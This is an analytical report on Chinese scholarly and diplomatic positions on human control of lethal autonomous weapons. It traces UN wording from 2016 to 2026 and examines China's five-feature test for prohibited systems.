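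The grades fit Wang's three grounds unevenly. They suit humanitarian law, because a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea puts fewer civilians at risk than a drone hunting vehicles in a town. They fit dignity less well, because if letting software choose a person to kill treats that person as a thing, the wrong is just as great when the weapon belongs to a lower-risk category. A dignity argument would support a single division between weapons that target people and weapons that target objects better than it would support a scale.

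### Sharkey's five levels and one weapon

Wang builds the grades using what the article calls Sharkey's 区分理论 ("theory of distinctions"). The article's English summary calls it the "Principle of Distinction", which is confusing because humanitarian law has a rule of the same name. Wang probably means Sharkey's scale of human supervision, which is the part of Sharkey's work most useful for grading.

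*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts the scale from research on how people supervise machines. Suppose a loitering munition (a small drone that carries a warhead and dives onto its target) is circling a farming valley, looking for rocket launchers, and a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes is parked by a barn.

| Level | What the software does | What the operator does | Sharkey's verdict |
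|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends her video | Studies the lorry and its surroundings, then decides whether to attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Lists five possible launchers | Chooses which to attack, if any | Acceptable if she really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects the lorry and asks permission | Approves or refuses | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects the lorry and starts a ten-second countdown | Can veto before it ends | Unacceptable |
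| 5 | Selects the lorry and dives | Nothing | Unacceptable |

Under Zhu Qichao and Long Kun's definitions, the operator is in the loop at level 3, since the munition halts and waits for her. Sharkey still rejects this level on psychological grounds. People can reason quickly and automatically or slowly and deliberately. Hurry or stress pushes them towards fast, automatic reasoning, in which they settle doubts too early, invent intentions and ignore evidence they can't see. They may think men loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles, or mistake a man firing a gun for a fighter because they haven't seen the wolf among his goats.

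Operators therefore tend to accept a computer's suggestions, which psychologists call automation bias. Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for managing Tomahawk missiles in flight. People who only had to approve the computer's recommendation became significantly less accurate when it was wrong. In the valley example, the software has drawn a box around the lorry, the pipes look like launch tubes, and the farmer who could correct that impression is outside the image.

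Level 4 adds time pressure, and the attack now goes ahead unless she objects. Sharkey's example is the Patriot system in Iraq, which shot down an American F/A-18 as well as the British Tornado, killing three airmen. A weakness of Level 2 is that if the software ranks the five vehicles, she will be inclined to choose the top one.

The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is less firm than the verdicts imply. If the lorry is the only large vehicle in the valley, the list of candidates has one entry and the two levels are almost the same. Sharkey ends with five conditions for meaningful control: full awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active mental involvement, enough time to deliberate and a quick way to abort. An operator at level 3 with half an hour of fuel left and a camera she can steer might satisfy all of them, while a rushed one at level 2 would not.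 Cummings's result also concerns cases in which the computer was wrong, so it shows that an operator's approval is a poor safeguard against bad recommendations but does not measure how often good software makes them.

Sharkey uses the scale to set a cut-off below which weapons are unacceptable. Regulators more often use grades to decide how many conditions to attach to something they allow. If Wang's grades work this way, a scale Sharkey designed to rule weapons out would help governments license them. This use would not be uniquely Chinese, since in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), both members of ICRAC, also built graded rules on Sharkey's levels.

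### Human control as coalition politics

*致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* ("The coalition politics of 'human control' in the global governance of lethal autonomous weapons") examines why governments disagree about human control, rather than what good control would be. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published it in January 2023. Zhu Rongsheng of the Qiyuan Laboratory, Qiao Guangyu (the Qiao-Franco of the "many shades of grey" study) and Su Shi, then an undergraduate, drew on GGE documents, 21 interviews with members of national delegations and notes from six meetings that they attended.

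Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues describe two coalitions. One is a group of developed countries led by the United States. It began to form in June 2021, when the United States submitted a joint paper on human judgement with Britain, Australia, Canada and Japan. In March 2022 these five countries and South Korea proposed voluntary "good practices" for a weapon's whole life, including user training and human oversight of testing. The six countries hold that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not yet exist, that present weapons are under meaningful human control, and that better technology will reduce the remaining risks.

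The other coalition formed out of impatience with the Non-Aligned Movement, whose many members could not agree. Six countries, including Costa Rica and the Philippines, submitted a joint paper in June 2021. By December 2022 the group had thirteen members, including Argentina, Nigeria and Palestine, and wanted a binding treaty. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons to avoid the risk of machines targeting people, and would require enough predictability, reliability and explainability for meaningful human control.

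Zhu and colleagues attribute the split to three inequalities. The first is that rich countries can develop the weapons and want to keep doing so, partly because they may run short of soldiers, while countries that cannot catch up have more reason to restrain those ahead. The second is that poor countries lack people and money for negotiations. Some sent one delegate, or an intern, and some asked campaigners to advise their delegations, which brought them closer to the campaigners' demand for a ban. The third is historical. The United States, Britain and France tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific islands, Russia said in 2017 that it had tried out more than 200 weapons in Syria, and the Palestinian delegation feared that other places would again be used as testing grounds.

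This account persuasively explains why "human control" remains vague, since each side can define the phrase to suit what it already wants. Its evidence for why countries act as they do is weaker. The only two interviews that Zhu and colleagues cite individually date from April 2017, four years before either coalition submitted a joint paper. The account also uses lack of resources to explain opposite behavior, with some poor countries hardly taking part and others campaigning for a ban. Austria, which is rich and wants a treaty, fits neither camp.

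Zhu and colleagues also write that, under pressure, developed countries gradually accepted the concept of human control. The American position in the UN report makes this doubtful. As Zamani notes, the United States was still arguing in 2024 that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties.

They think moral pressure from the thirteen and the campaigners could produce a new CCW protocol, but probably not one that meets strict demands for human control. They see the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a victory of moral politics over power politics, but a narrow one, since it leaves armies free to point powerful lasers at satellites. They recommend putting ethics first (伦理先行) and believe the major powers are already tightening supervision through non-binding rules, including NATO's AI strategy, the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI and China's position paper of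 December 2021.

That paper is all they mention about China, which belongs to neither of their coalitions. They are more candid about the major powers as a group, which they expect may give machines more of the authority to fire in order to keep a military edge. They fear a "hyperwar" (极速战) too fast for humans to react to, in which armies rush unreliable systems into use, commanders rely too much on machine advice, and weapons strike dams or hospitals by mistake.

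In *致命性自主武器国际规范大国立场差异分析* (2024), Chen Genfeng and Sun Xuefeng, also of Tsinghua, describe a more complicated link between strength and policy. They compare only the major powers and find that the most capable and those with limited capability tend to oppose binding limits, while those furthest behind tend to support them. Powers with leading but not top capability usually take a middle position that outside pressure can shift. If they are right, a country's view of human control could change as its arms industry improves, even if its ethical views stay the same.

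### Tsinghua's glossary

CISS also convened a working group to define military AI terms. Its *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the plainest Chinese definition of meaningful human control. The group first warns that this is "not an official military term" but a concept that scholars developed in their papers. The group understands it to mean that people confirm what the weapon does at critical points, such as target verification, aiming and the moment before a strike, so that the decision does not rest on sensors or software alone.

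The CISS group's definition is stricter than Roff and Moyes's proposal in that it requires a person to confirm the strike beforehand, which Roff and Moyes would sometimes waive. But it is looser about what that person needs, since it doesn't specify how much she must know or how much time she must have, and her confirmation can be exactly what Sharkey rejects at level 3. The definition is closer to "human in the loop" than to meaningful human control.

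The group puts much of the rest under controllability, which it says is "also known as 'human control'". Controllability means that people can direct, supervise, evaluate, interrupt or end what an AI system does throughout its life, from research to use. The group defines human-machine interaction far more narrowly, as the exchange of information between a user and a computer to carry out a task.

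Another entry, which describes the chain of decision, does not fit easily with this. In it, the AI system identifies the target and then confirms that it is a lawful object of attack. The next steps are authorisation, which gives the system power to act within set limits under human supervision, and "decision confirmation", a review of the system's decision. The group does not specify who carries out that review. In the valley example, the software could therefore classify the lorry as both a launcher and a lawful target, and a person would have to confirm both classifications for the weapon to meet the group's definition of meaningful human control.

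Four of the group's fourteen members held or had held posts at PLA universities, including Zhu Qichao, who translated Scharre's book, and two retired senior colonels. Another member, Li Qiang, directs a military law institute at a civilian university. Specialists close to the armed forces thus reduced the concept to a series of checkpoints, which are easier to write into a procedure than a requirement for understanding.

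### Lawyers who build on something else

Some Chinese lawyers want limits on autonomous weapons but don't base them on meaningful human control. In *致命性自主武器的国际法规制研究* ("Regulating lethal autonomous weapons under international law"), Pan Kun, a doctoral student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, classes these weapons as ordinary military equipment and considers a complete ban unachievable and poorly justified. Pan would keep AI out of weapons that are already illegal and improve the legal review of the rest.

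Pan proposes new treaties only for the use of AI to upgrade nuclear weapons and for the highest level of military command, from which Pan would bar fully autonomous AI. Pan worries about the loss of "human military sovereignty" (人类军事主权), meaning humanity's authority over its own armed forces. These treaties would protect human control of the war but leave control of each attack to existing law, so the munition over the valley could operate at level 5 if it passed its review.

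Fu Shuju (2024) of Beijing Normal University starts from the Martens Clause, which protects people under the principles of humanity and public conscience where no treaty applies. Fu is concerned that AI weapons undermine accountability, and proposes stronger review before use, standards during use and better ways to hold people to account afterwards. Much of these proposals overlaps with Wang's plan, which suggests that much of the regulation Wang wants does not depend on defining "meaningful" first.

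### Foreign colleagues and the Chinese government

Wang uses the concept much as foreign academics do, justifying it on the same legal and moral grounds, making the same criticism that it is vague, and drawing on a British roboticist to help clarify it. Zamani distinguishes between treating meaningful human control as a moral imperative, as an operational test, and as a way to secure compliance with the law. Wang combines the moral and legal versions, and the CISS group chooses the operational one. Zamani would advise against using it as an operational test, because he thinks the concept works better as a framework for reviewing and governing weapons than as a standard for soldiers in battle.

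The Chinese writers differ more clearly from campaigners such as Article 36, who want commitments from governments. Wang also wants binding law, but the Chinese writers are mostly interested in classifying weapons, explaining diplomacy or defining terms. None of them applies the concept to a Chinese weapon, which limits what readers can learn about the PLA from their work, even where the reasoning is sound.

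These scholars' standing with the government is hard to judge from their posts. Wang works for a Party institution, but the article appeared in an academic journal under Wang's name. The National Social Science Fund, China's main state source of grants in these subjects, helped fund the work of Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues, Pan and Fu. A grant shows that officials thought the topic worth studying but does not commit them to the findings. Chen and Sun advise Beijing to stay active in the UN talks and coordinate more with other countries, as scholars do when they hope to influence policy.

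The CISS group's use of sources is the best guide to the difference between what China has said and what scholars have written. The group takes its text on autonomous weapons, and on the kinds that China would prohibit or permit, from the government's 2022 working paper. For meaningful human control, it offers only "our understanding". Its members have good access to the armed forces and evidently saw this difference.

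Foreign writers do not always distinguish "meaningful human control" from "human control". Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with a Cambridge forum, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has consistently told the GGE that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control. However, the Chinese phrase he quotes is "always under human control", without "meaningful".

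## The words China uses at the United Nations

In a March 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Gerald Mako claimed that China insists on meaningful human control. Readers can check this against the wording Chinese diplomats have put on record at the United Nations since 2016.

### From "vague concepts" to "human control"

By contrast, the earliest of these papers, China's *Position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016), said that lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) had to be defined before anything else about them could be discussed. It called for a strict definition of "the mode of human involvement and the human role", and said that "such vague concepts" as human judgement or meaningful human control could not replace that definition.

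China objected to the two phrases as too loose for a treaty. That was a fair point in 2016, when even Roff and Moyes left governments to define the amount of control. China did not object to human control itself. In the same paper, it said these weapons could not make proportionate decisions, doubted that they could tell soldiers from civilians, and supported a binding protocol on their use to fill "the legal gap".

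In its 2018 paper for the GGE, China repeated the complaint more mildly, calling the two phrases rather general and asking for clarification. It preferred to discuss human-machine interaction (人机交互), which it said would help keep weapons under human control. The diplomats use this term for the whole relationship between people and a weapon, including its design and testing. The term commits a government to less than "control" does, since an engineer who tests a drone's software has interacted with the drone but cannot refuse a strike.

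"Human control" became the standard phrase in December 2021. Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, presented a position paper on military AI at the CCW's Sixth Review Conference and called for international rules to prevent an arms race, the South China Morning Post reported. In the paper, China asks countries to ensure that the weapon systems concerned are always under human control (有关武器系统永远处于人类控制之下) and that people can halt them at any time. The requirement about halting is more useful to the officer with four drones because it specifies something she must be able to do.

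In its working paper of July 2022, China uses both "human control" and "necessary human-machine interaction", and says it would accept autonomous weapons only if they were permanently under human control. The paper does not use the word "meaningful". China's other paper that year is about the ethics of AI in general.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that AI should always remain under human control (始终处于人类控制之下). That sentence is about developers of any kind of AI, though Mako cites the initiative as stressing human oversight in military applications. On military AI, the initiative says that countries, especially major powers, should be prudent and responsible.

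Some later statements don't mention human control. In October 2025, a Chinese delegate asked the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that military AI be "safe, reliable and controllable" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). A month later, China's *Working paper* (2025) for the annual CCW meeting used the phrase "people centered and AI for good". Both texts also cover landmines and the arms trade and give AI only a paragraph or two, so they probably omit human control for lack of space. China's separate 2025 submission on military AI did include it.

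The Foreign Ministry used another variant outside the United Nations in 2026, at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that Li Chijiang of the ministry's arms control department presented China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" there. Neither China nor the United States joined the summit's declaration.

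| Text | Words for the human role | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, 2016 | "Human involvement", "human role" | |
| GGE paper, 2018 | Human-machine interaction | 人机交互 |
| Position paper on military AI, 2021 | Always under human control | 永远处于人类控制之下 |
| Working paper, July 2022 | "Human control", "necessary human-machine interaction" | 人类控制, 人机交互 |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Always under human control (all AI) | 始终处于人类控制之下 |
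| Submission on military AI, 2025 | People control the weapon systems concerned | 由人控制相关武器系统 |
| First Committee statement, 2025 | "Controllable" | 可控 |
| CCW working paper, 2025 | "People centered" | 以人为本 |

### Do Chinese delegates say "meaningful"?

In this series, China is known to have discussed "meaningful human control" at any length only in two early papers, which criticised it. Speeches might be less careful than papers, so it is useful to check the GGE's last session, held from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes the debates. On 1 September the Chinese delegate said that "human control should be a core element" of the paragraph on the human role. The delegate did not call that control "meaningful", either then or in speeches that morning and the day before about which weapons the text should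 cover.

Speech-recognition software produced these transcripts, and the Chinese delegate seems to have spoken mostly through an interpreter, so one missing English word would prove little by itself. But the same software recorded others using the full phrase, while China used a different one. In the United Nations transcript of that morning, Sweden recalled years of broad support for "meaningful human control", Peru said it had supported the concept in the past, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots used the phrase as the name for everything under discussion.

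Mako's claim about China's wording is wrong. A Chinese delegate may have said "meaningful human control" at some meeting in the past decade, but a government that insisted on the phrase would have put it in its papers. Mako may have meant it as a general label, since he defines it as people keeping enough oversight, judgement and accountability over a weapon's critical functions. But the label credits China with a standard for the quality of control. If the officer can abort her drones' attack but does not know what they have found, an official could reasonably say that the drones are under human control, even though they fail Article 36's standard.

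China's preferred phrase, "human control", is also no more precise than the one it rejected. In 2016 China asked for a strict definition of the human role, but in 2021 it settled on "human control" without defining it.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

Most other governments in the GGE had meanwhile come to support a longer phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft dated 18 December 2025, calls for such judgement and control to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. The phrase combines the American word, "judgement", with the campaigners' word, "control", and "context-appropriate" lets the amount vary with the situation. In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), a group of governments noted "growing convergence"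 around the phrase. Delegates at that session were still debating what it meant, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

The December draft gives the phrase content by listing measures that states "should" take:

- Run the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
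- Make sure its users can anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself.
- Prevent it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Confine it to a set perimeter and to military objects.

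The officer who drew a square on her map, named launchers as the target and allowed a forty-minute search had already taken several of these measures. She would also need to cap the number of strikes and have some way to end the attack. The list does not require her to approve each launcher, and if the drones can disable themselves, she may not need an abort button. The phrase is therefore compatible with a human on the loop, and in some cases with a human out of the loop.

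Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) identifies another gap in the draft, which calls for human judgement and control but does not clearly prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. The organisation wanted the text to ban these weapons explicitly and did not mind whether it used "meaningful human control" or the longer phrase.

### The fight over one adjective

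By the final session the phrase no longer included "context-appropriate", and a separate paragraph described the context instead. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, then proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". He said several delegations found the wording unclear because "human" was so close to "control".

The new word order matters because it allows for control that no human exercises. The United States welcomed it, arguing that the group had never agreed on "human control" and that weapons had contained automated controls for decades. Israel said the old order could suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan replied that people set a weapon's area, duration and targets, so control is human, just as judgement is, and that the new wording might imply that "a machine could control itself". Finland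 gave grounds for this worry when it told the group that a weapon's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack after people no longer could.

To balance the change, the chair added a sentence saying that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine that the use will comply with the law. New Zealand, Norway and others feared that a single decision before launch would then count as enough control. Ireland proposed that people must also keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds.

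China sided with Pakistan and the African states against the United States on the order of the words. According to the United Nations transcript, China's delegate said that judgment was very important but already part of human control, then offered to accept "human judgment and control" to bring the sides together. China thus agreed to one of the two terms it had dismissed as vague in 2016. Mako had correctly predicted "modest concessions on terminology around human judgment".

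### What China wanted to take out

China's other requests that afternoon concerned the measures, and most would have weakened the text. It wanted to keep the limit on target types but drop those on scale, duration and area, which it found "quite limiting". In the officer's order, "launchers" would remain a recommended limit, but the ten-kilometre square and the forty minutes would not. She needs those two limits to know, when she launches the drones, who might be living where they search.

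The delegate argued that an attack should be judged by whether it complies with humanitarian law, and that different battles require different ways of complying. A time limit matters more over a town than over the open sea. But the ICRC's representative had already pointed out that the text sets no maximum area or time, so a force at sea could choose generous limits and still comply with it. The objection would be stronger if the draft set numerical limits.

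China also argued that the rule against weapons changing their own mission might require constant human control and exclude reliable human authorisation. For example, if the drones found no launchers but could attack fuel lorries instead, the officer might have approved that switch before take-off. China apparently wanted such approval to count under the rule. Turkey asked for something similar that morning, so that weapons could complete a mission when jamming cuts their communications.

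The delegate read out replacement text on deactivation in English: "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed" during development. China noted that some small weapons shut themselves down when they lose their link, which is the safer response to jamming. The replacement is still weaker than China's 2021 position paper, which called for weapons that people can halt at any time, because it lets designers decide when the feature is needed.

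China was more flexible about the "responsible" chain of command, saying it could accept the word "responsible" although it was subjective. It then asked the chair to delete everything after "in particular" in the same measure, arguing that legal obligations are internal affairs with no uniform standard. In the December version, that passage calls for the human's legal assessment to focus on the effects of finding, selecting and attacking targets, and for due regard to ethics.

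Other countries also wanted a looser list. The United States, South Korea and Israel regarded the measures as options, and Israel suggested deleting or heavily qualifying the examples of limits. Italy, Spain, Denmark and Germany supported removing the cap on the number of attacks. China stood out for defending the words "human control" more firmly than the United States did while also asking to remove much of the guidance on how an officer should exercise it.

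### Which weapons the words would cover

The phrase about human control applies only to weapons that meet the text's description of LAWS, so a narrower description would apply the duty to fewer weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, China proposed on 31 August that LAWS be described as weapons designed to kill people. It also wanted to delete a sentence saying that a weapon still counts as LAWS when a person has programmed a set of potential targets. China feared that the sentence would cover ordinary missiles. Without it, an army could argue that the officer's drones were not LAWS because somebody had programmed them to recognize a launcher.

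Delegates also argued about the draft's exclusion of weapons sent after a specific target. Brazil pointed out on 31 August that a loitering munition might search for its target for hours or days while the surroundings changed. It wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the time and circumstances of the attack. The chair's version referred to the "moment of engagement". China replied the next day that weapons set off by their targets have existed since the First World War, so nobody can fix the moment in advance, and that the condition would bring many weapons that are not autonomous within the draft's scope. It was willing to have the moment "taken into account", but not to make it a requirement.

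China lost the argument about design, and the sentence it wanted to delete stayed in the text. According to another United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the group adopted its report that the description depends on what a system can do, not the purpose it was designed for. He added that a weapon that chooses its own targets within a class still fits the description.

### What the September report kept

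The report that went to the Review Conference kept a working description of LAWS and a set of elements for a possible instrument. Its near-final text described the human role as "control and human judgment", the word order that the United States preferred and China had argued against. Turkey's statement that evening refers to the phrase "throughout the text" and to a paragraph on mission parameters, so the measure on mission parameters seems to have survived in some form.

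Turkey said it would accept the report on the understanding that these words create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control. That is one government's reading, but the United States had also told the group that control and human judgement should not be legal standards. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for the newsletter Spoiler Alert, calls the adopted report heavily watered down and attributes this to American and Russian pressure. The article does not mention China. The group works by consensus, so any party could have blocked the report, and China at least chose not to.

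### An abstention and a mandate

China had also taken a middle position in New York. On 6 November 2025 the First Committee adopted a draft resolution urging the GGE to finish its work, with 156 states in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it and China abstained, the Lieber Institute article reports. The abstention is consistent with China's view that the CCW is the most appropriate forum, since the resolution supported the GGE's work but also called for a broader approach that included ethics and security. It also suggests that China may not be enthusiastic about a treaty.

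The Seventh Review Conference, the meeting at which CCW parties could order treaty negotiations, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. In Løvold's account, closed-door bargaining then weakened the proposal almost word by word. The "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, and finally "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still included the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were no longer in the text.

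The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They left its legal status open, so the work could produce a binding protocol, voluntary guidance or nothing. Any government can still veto the result. Løvold names only Russia and the United States as resisting, which suggests that China did not lead the opposition but does not show that it pressed for negotiations. China accepted the final wording along with everyone else.

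### "When the conditions are mature"

China says it wants a binding treaty, but not yet. Mako quotes a 2024 statement supporting one "when conditions are ripe", and China's October 2025 statement to the First Committee uses "when the conditions are mature". Both phrases probably translate 条件成熟. In the October statement, China says governments should first agree on a working description of the weapons and the scope of regulation.

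This can be read charitably as caution about definitions. China called definitions a precondition in 2016, long before anyone was close to a treaty text, and has held that view since. Its concern about missiles is also reasonable, because a government should know which of its weapons a treaty would ban. The protocol on blinding lasers, which China chose as its model in 2016, covers one narrow kind of weapon that lawyers could describe fairly easily. In August 2026 China warned that too narrow a scope would leave loopholes and too broad a scope would hold back future technology.

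Mako reads the condition as a way to delay. It lets Beijing voice humanitarian principles at little risk while leaving room for the autonomous weapons it is developing. China has not said how anyone would recognise mature conditions, and the consensus rule allows it to decide for itself. New technology will also keep raising questions of definition. Pakistan told the GGE that no arms control agreement under the convention had begun with a perfect description of its subject, and that negotiators refine these descriptions as they go. If that is right, a definition need not come first. China's edits of 1 September also fit this reading better, because a government waiting for precision would not usually ask for "as needed" and object to uniform standards.

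The view that China is being cautious explains the 2016 paper well, but events have made it harder to sustain. The September 2026 report gave a working description of LAWS that every party accepted, one of the two things China had asked for eleven months earlier. The other, the scope of regulation, is still unsettled. If definitions are the real obstacle, Chinese delegates should be able to say during the new two-year mandate what is still missing, and to support a binding text once they have it. Until now they have not had to do either, because Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate".

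## China's test for unacceptable autonomous weapons

Chinese diplomats say a treaty needs a definition, and they proposed one in 2018 and again in 2022. The later proposal, China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), is only three pages long, but it is the most specific known Chinese government text on which autonomous weapons should be illegal. China suggests dividing these weapons into an unacceptable class, which countries would prohibit, and an acceptable class, which they would regulate.

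Other governments had already proposed combining prohibitions with regulations. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a comparison for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, lists drafts by Chile and Mexico in 2021 and by Argentina, the Philippines and six other countries in July 2022. China added a list of five features that mark a weapon as unacceptable.

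### The five features

The list dates from the 2018 paper, and China barely changed the wording in 2022. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) quotes the 2018 version in full.

| Feature | Wording in 2022 | Difference in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means" | "Lethal" describes the means, not the payload |
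| Autonomy | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task" | None |
| Impossibility for termination | "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation" | "The device" instead of "the operation" |
| Indiscriminate killing | The device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets" | "Effects" instead of "killing" in the feature's name |
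| Evolution | The device learns by itself from its environment and expands its functions and capabilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations" | "In a way" instead of "in a degree" |

The United Nations circulated the 2022 paper in English only, so differences this small may be a translator's choices.

Under this definition, lethality depends on the warhead rather than the target. A munition that homes in on radars is lethal because it carries enough explosive to kill, even if its users never aim it at people. In August 2026 China asked the GGE for a narrower description, limited to weapons designed to kill people.

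A weapon has the feature of autonomy only if no human intervenes at any point in its task. If an operator confirms even one target out of forty, the weapon doesn't meet this condition. It is less clear whether the order to launch counts as intervention. If the task includes that order, almost no weapon launched by a person would have the feature, so China presumably means only intervention after launch.

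China defines indiscriminate killing very narrowly. For example, a drone might attack every lorry in a valley because its software cannot tell a lorry from a rocket launcher. That would be a dreadful weapon, but it does not attack houses, so a lawyer could argue that it does not kill "regardless" of targets.

Evolution is probably the hardest feature to test for, because it is unclear whose expectations count. They might be those of the engineer who trained the software or of the officer who launches the weapon, and an officer with a week's training will be surprised more often. China partly concedes the difficulty by asking for "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

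### What changed in 2022

In 2018 China used the five features to define all lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon without them fell outside the talks. In 2022 it used the same five features to define only the unacceptable class, which widened the range of weapons it was willing to discuss. A drone with an abort command, which the 2018 definition excluded, now counts as an autonomous weapon that countries should regulate.

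China's proposed ban may also have widened. On 13 April 2018, the Chinese delegation called for a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) cites the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots as reporting that the delegation stressed "use only", so countries could still have developed and built the weapons. In 2022, China proposed a legal instrument to "prohibit such weapons systems", without limiting the ban to use. But it again named the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as the example to follow, and that protocol bans the use and transfer of the lasers but does not mention development or production. China separately asks countries for "self-restraint" in research and development, which suggests that it did not expect the ban to cover them.

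China has not restated the test in its more recent papers. Its November 2025 working paper refers to earlier position papers on military AI and AI ethics but does not list the five features or the two classes. In 2023, China was still waiting for governments to agree on a definition, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, so it seems to treat its own test as a starting point for negotiation.

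### What an acceptable weapon must do

An acceptable weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as it is always under human control. China explains this to mean that people can use the weapon in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner" and suspend it at any time, and that in military operations it complies with the basic principles of IHL, such as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

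Under these requirements, nobody has to approve a strike, so a weapon with a human on the loop can qualify. But the words "at any time" rule out a missile that nobody can recall after launch, even if an operator chose its target. China may not regard such a missile as autonomous, since it asks the GGE to distinguish remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons, but the paper does not define these terms.

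Compliance with IHL is an odd test for a type of weapon. The rolling text of the GGE on LAWS states that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Using the same munition can be lawful over an empty plateau and unlawful over a market, depending on who launches it and what they know. Examining a weapon in a factory therefore cannot permanently establish that it is acceptable, because that also depends on the orders for its use and its surroundings.

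China leaves most of the regulating to individual countries. It supports a "tiered and categorized" approach, which Wang Zhitao later took up, but adds that governments should choose measures that suit their own situations. On this point the Chinese paper is close to the good practices that the United States and five allies had proposed that March, which, in Anand and Puscas's summary, countries would also apply through their own national systems. China also calls for human-machine interaction throughout a weapon's life, training in law and ethics, and exchanges between countries such as case studies and scenario workshops.

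### One combination in thirty-two

China writes in paragraph 11 that the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five features. In paragraph 12, it calls weapons "with all of the five characteristics" clearly anti-human and proposes prohibiting them. It does not state explicitly whether a weapon with only four of the features is unacceptable.

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover only one of the 32 possible combinations of present and absent features. Half of the 32 are non-lethal, and China wants the CCW to exclude non-lethal systems. The ban would still miss 15 of the 16 lethal combinations.

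China's test for unacceptable autonomous weapons sets a very high threshold. The weapons it would miss include many ordinary anti-personnel landmines, which have four of the five features: they are lethal, operate without human intervention once laid, cannot be switched off, and explode whether a soldier or a child steps on them. They fall outside the class only because they cannot learn. Other treaties restrict landmines, so China's proposal would not make them lawful.

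The words "not limited to" could also be read more openly, with the features as warning signs to which governments may add others. A sensible version would require lethality and autonomy, plus at least one of the other three features. If any one feature were enough, a rifle would be unacceptable for being lethal. Seven of the 32 possible combinations meet this condition, including the landmine's. China does not propose this rule anywhere.

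Without such a rule, the open list could even narrow the ban. If a weapon must have every listed feature to be banned, adding a sixth would cut the banned share of possible feature combinations from one in 32 to one in 64. The phrase 包括但不限于 ("including but not limited to") may also be there out of habit, since it is standard in Chinese contracts and regulations.

The cumulative reading fits the proposed treaty better, because China mentions a prohibition only for weapons with all five features. But paragraph 12 makes the five features sufficient for a ban without making them necessary, so a Chinese diplomat could defend either reading without contradicting the text.

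Under both readings, some weapons belong to neither category. For example, a drone that searches for and attacks only rocket launchers, does not learn and cannot be recalled lacks two of the five features, so it is not clearly prohibited. It is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. Yet in paragraph 10 China proposes to classify autonomous weapons into "two categories", which suggests that every weapon would belong to one or the other.

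A lethal weapon meets the requirements for the acceptable class only if it has none of the other four features, assuming that a weapon which learns beyond its users' expectations is not "reliable and manageable". This leaves a large gap between the two classes: of the sixteen lethal combinations, one is clearly prohibited, one can be acceptable and fourteen are neither. These numbers are only a rough guide, because some combinations are much more likely than others and a feature can be partly present. For example, an operator who controls a drone for only the first half of its flight has neither been absent "during the entire process" nor kept it "always" under control.

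Governments could close the gap by prohibiting every weapon that fails the requirements for acceptability, or by accepting every weapon that lacks one of the five features. The first rule would be among the strictest proposed, and the second among the loosest. In its September 2026 edits to the GGE text, China asked for deactivation features only "as needed", so it probably does not favour the first rule.

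### Five weapons under two proposals

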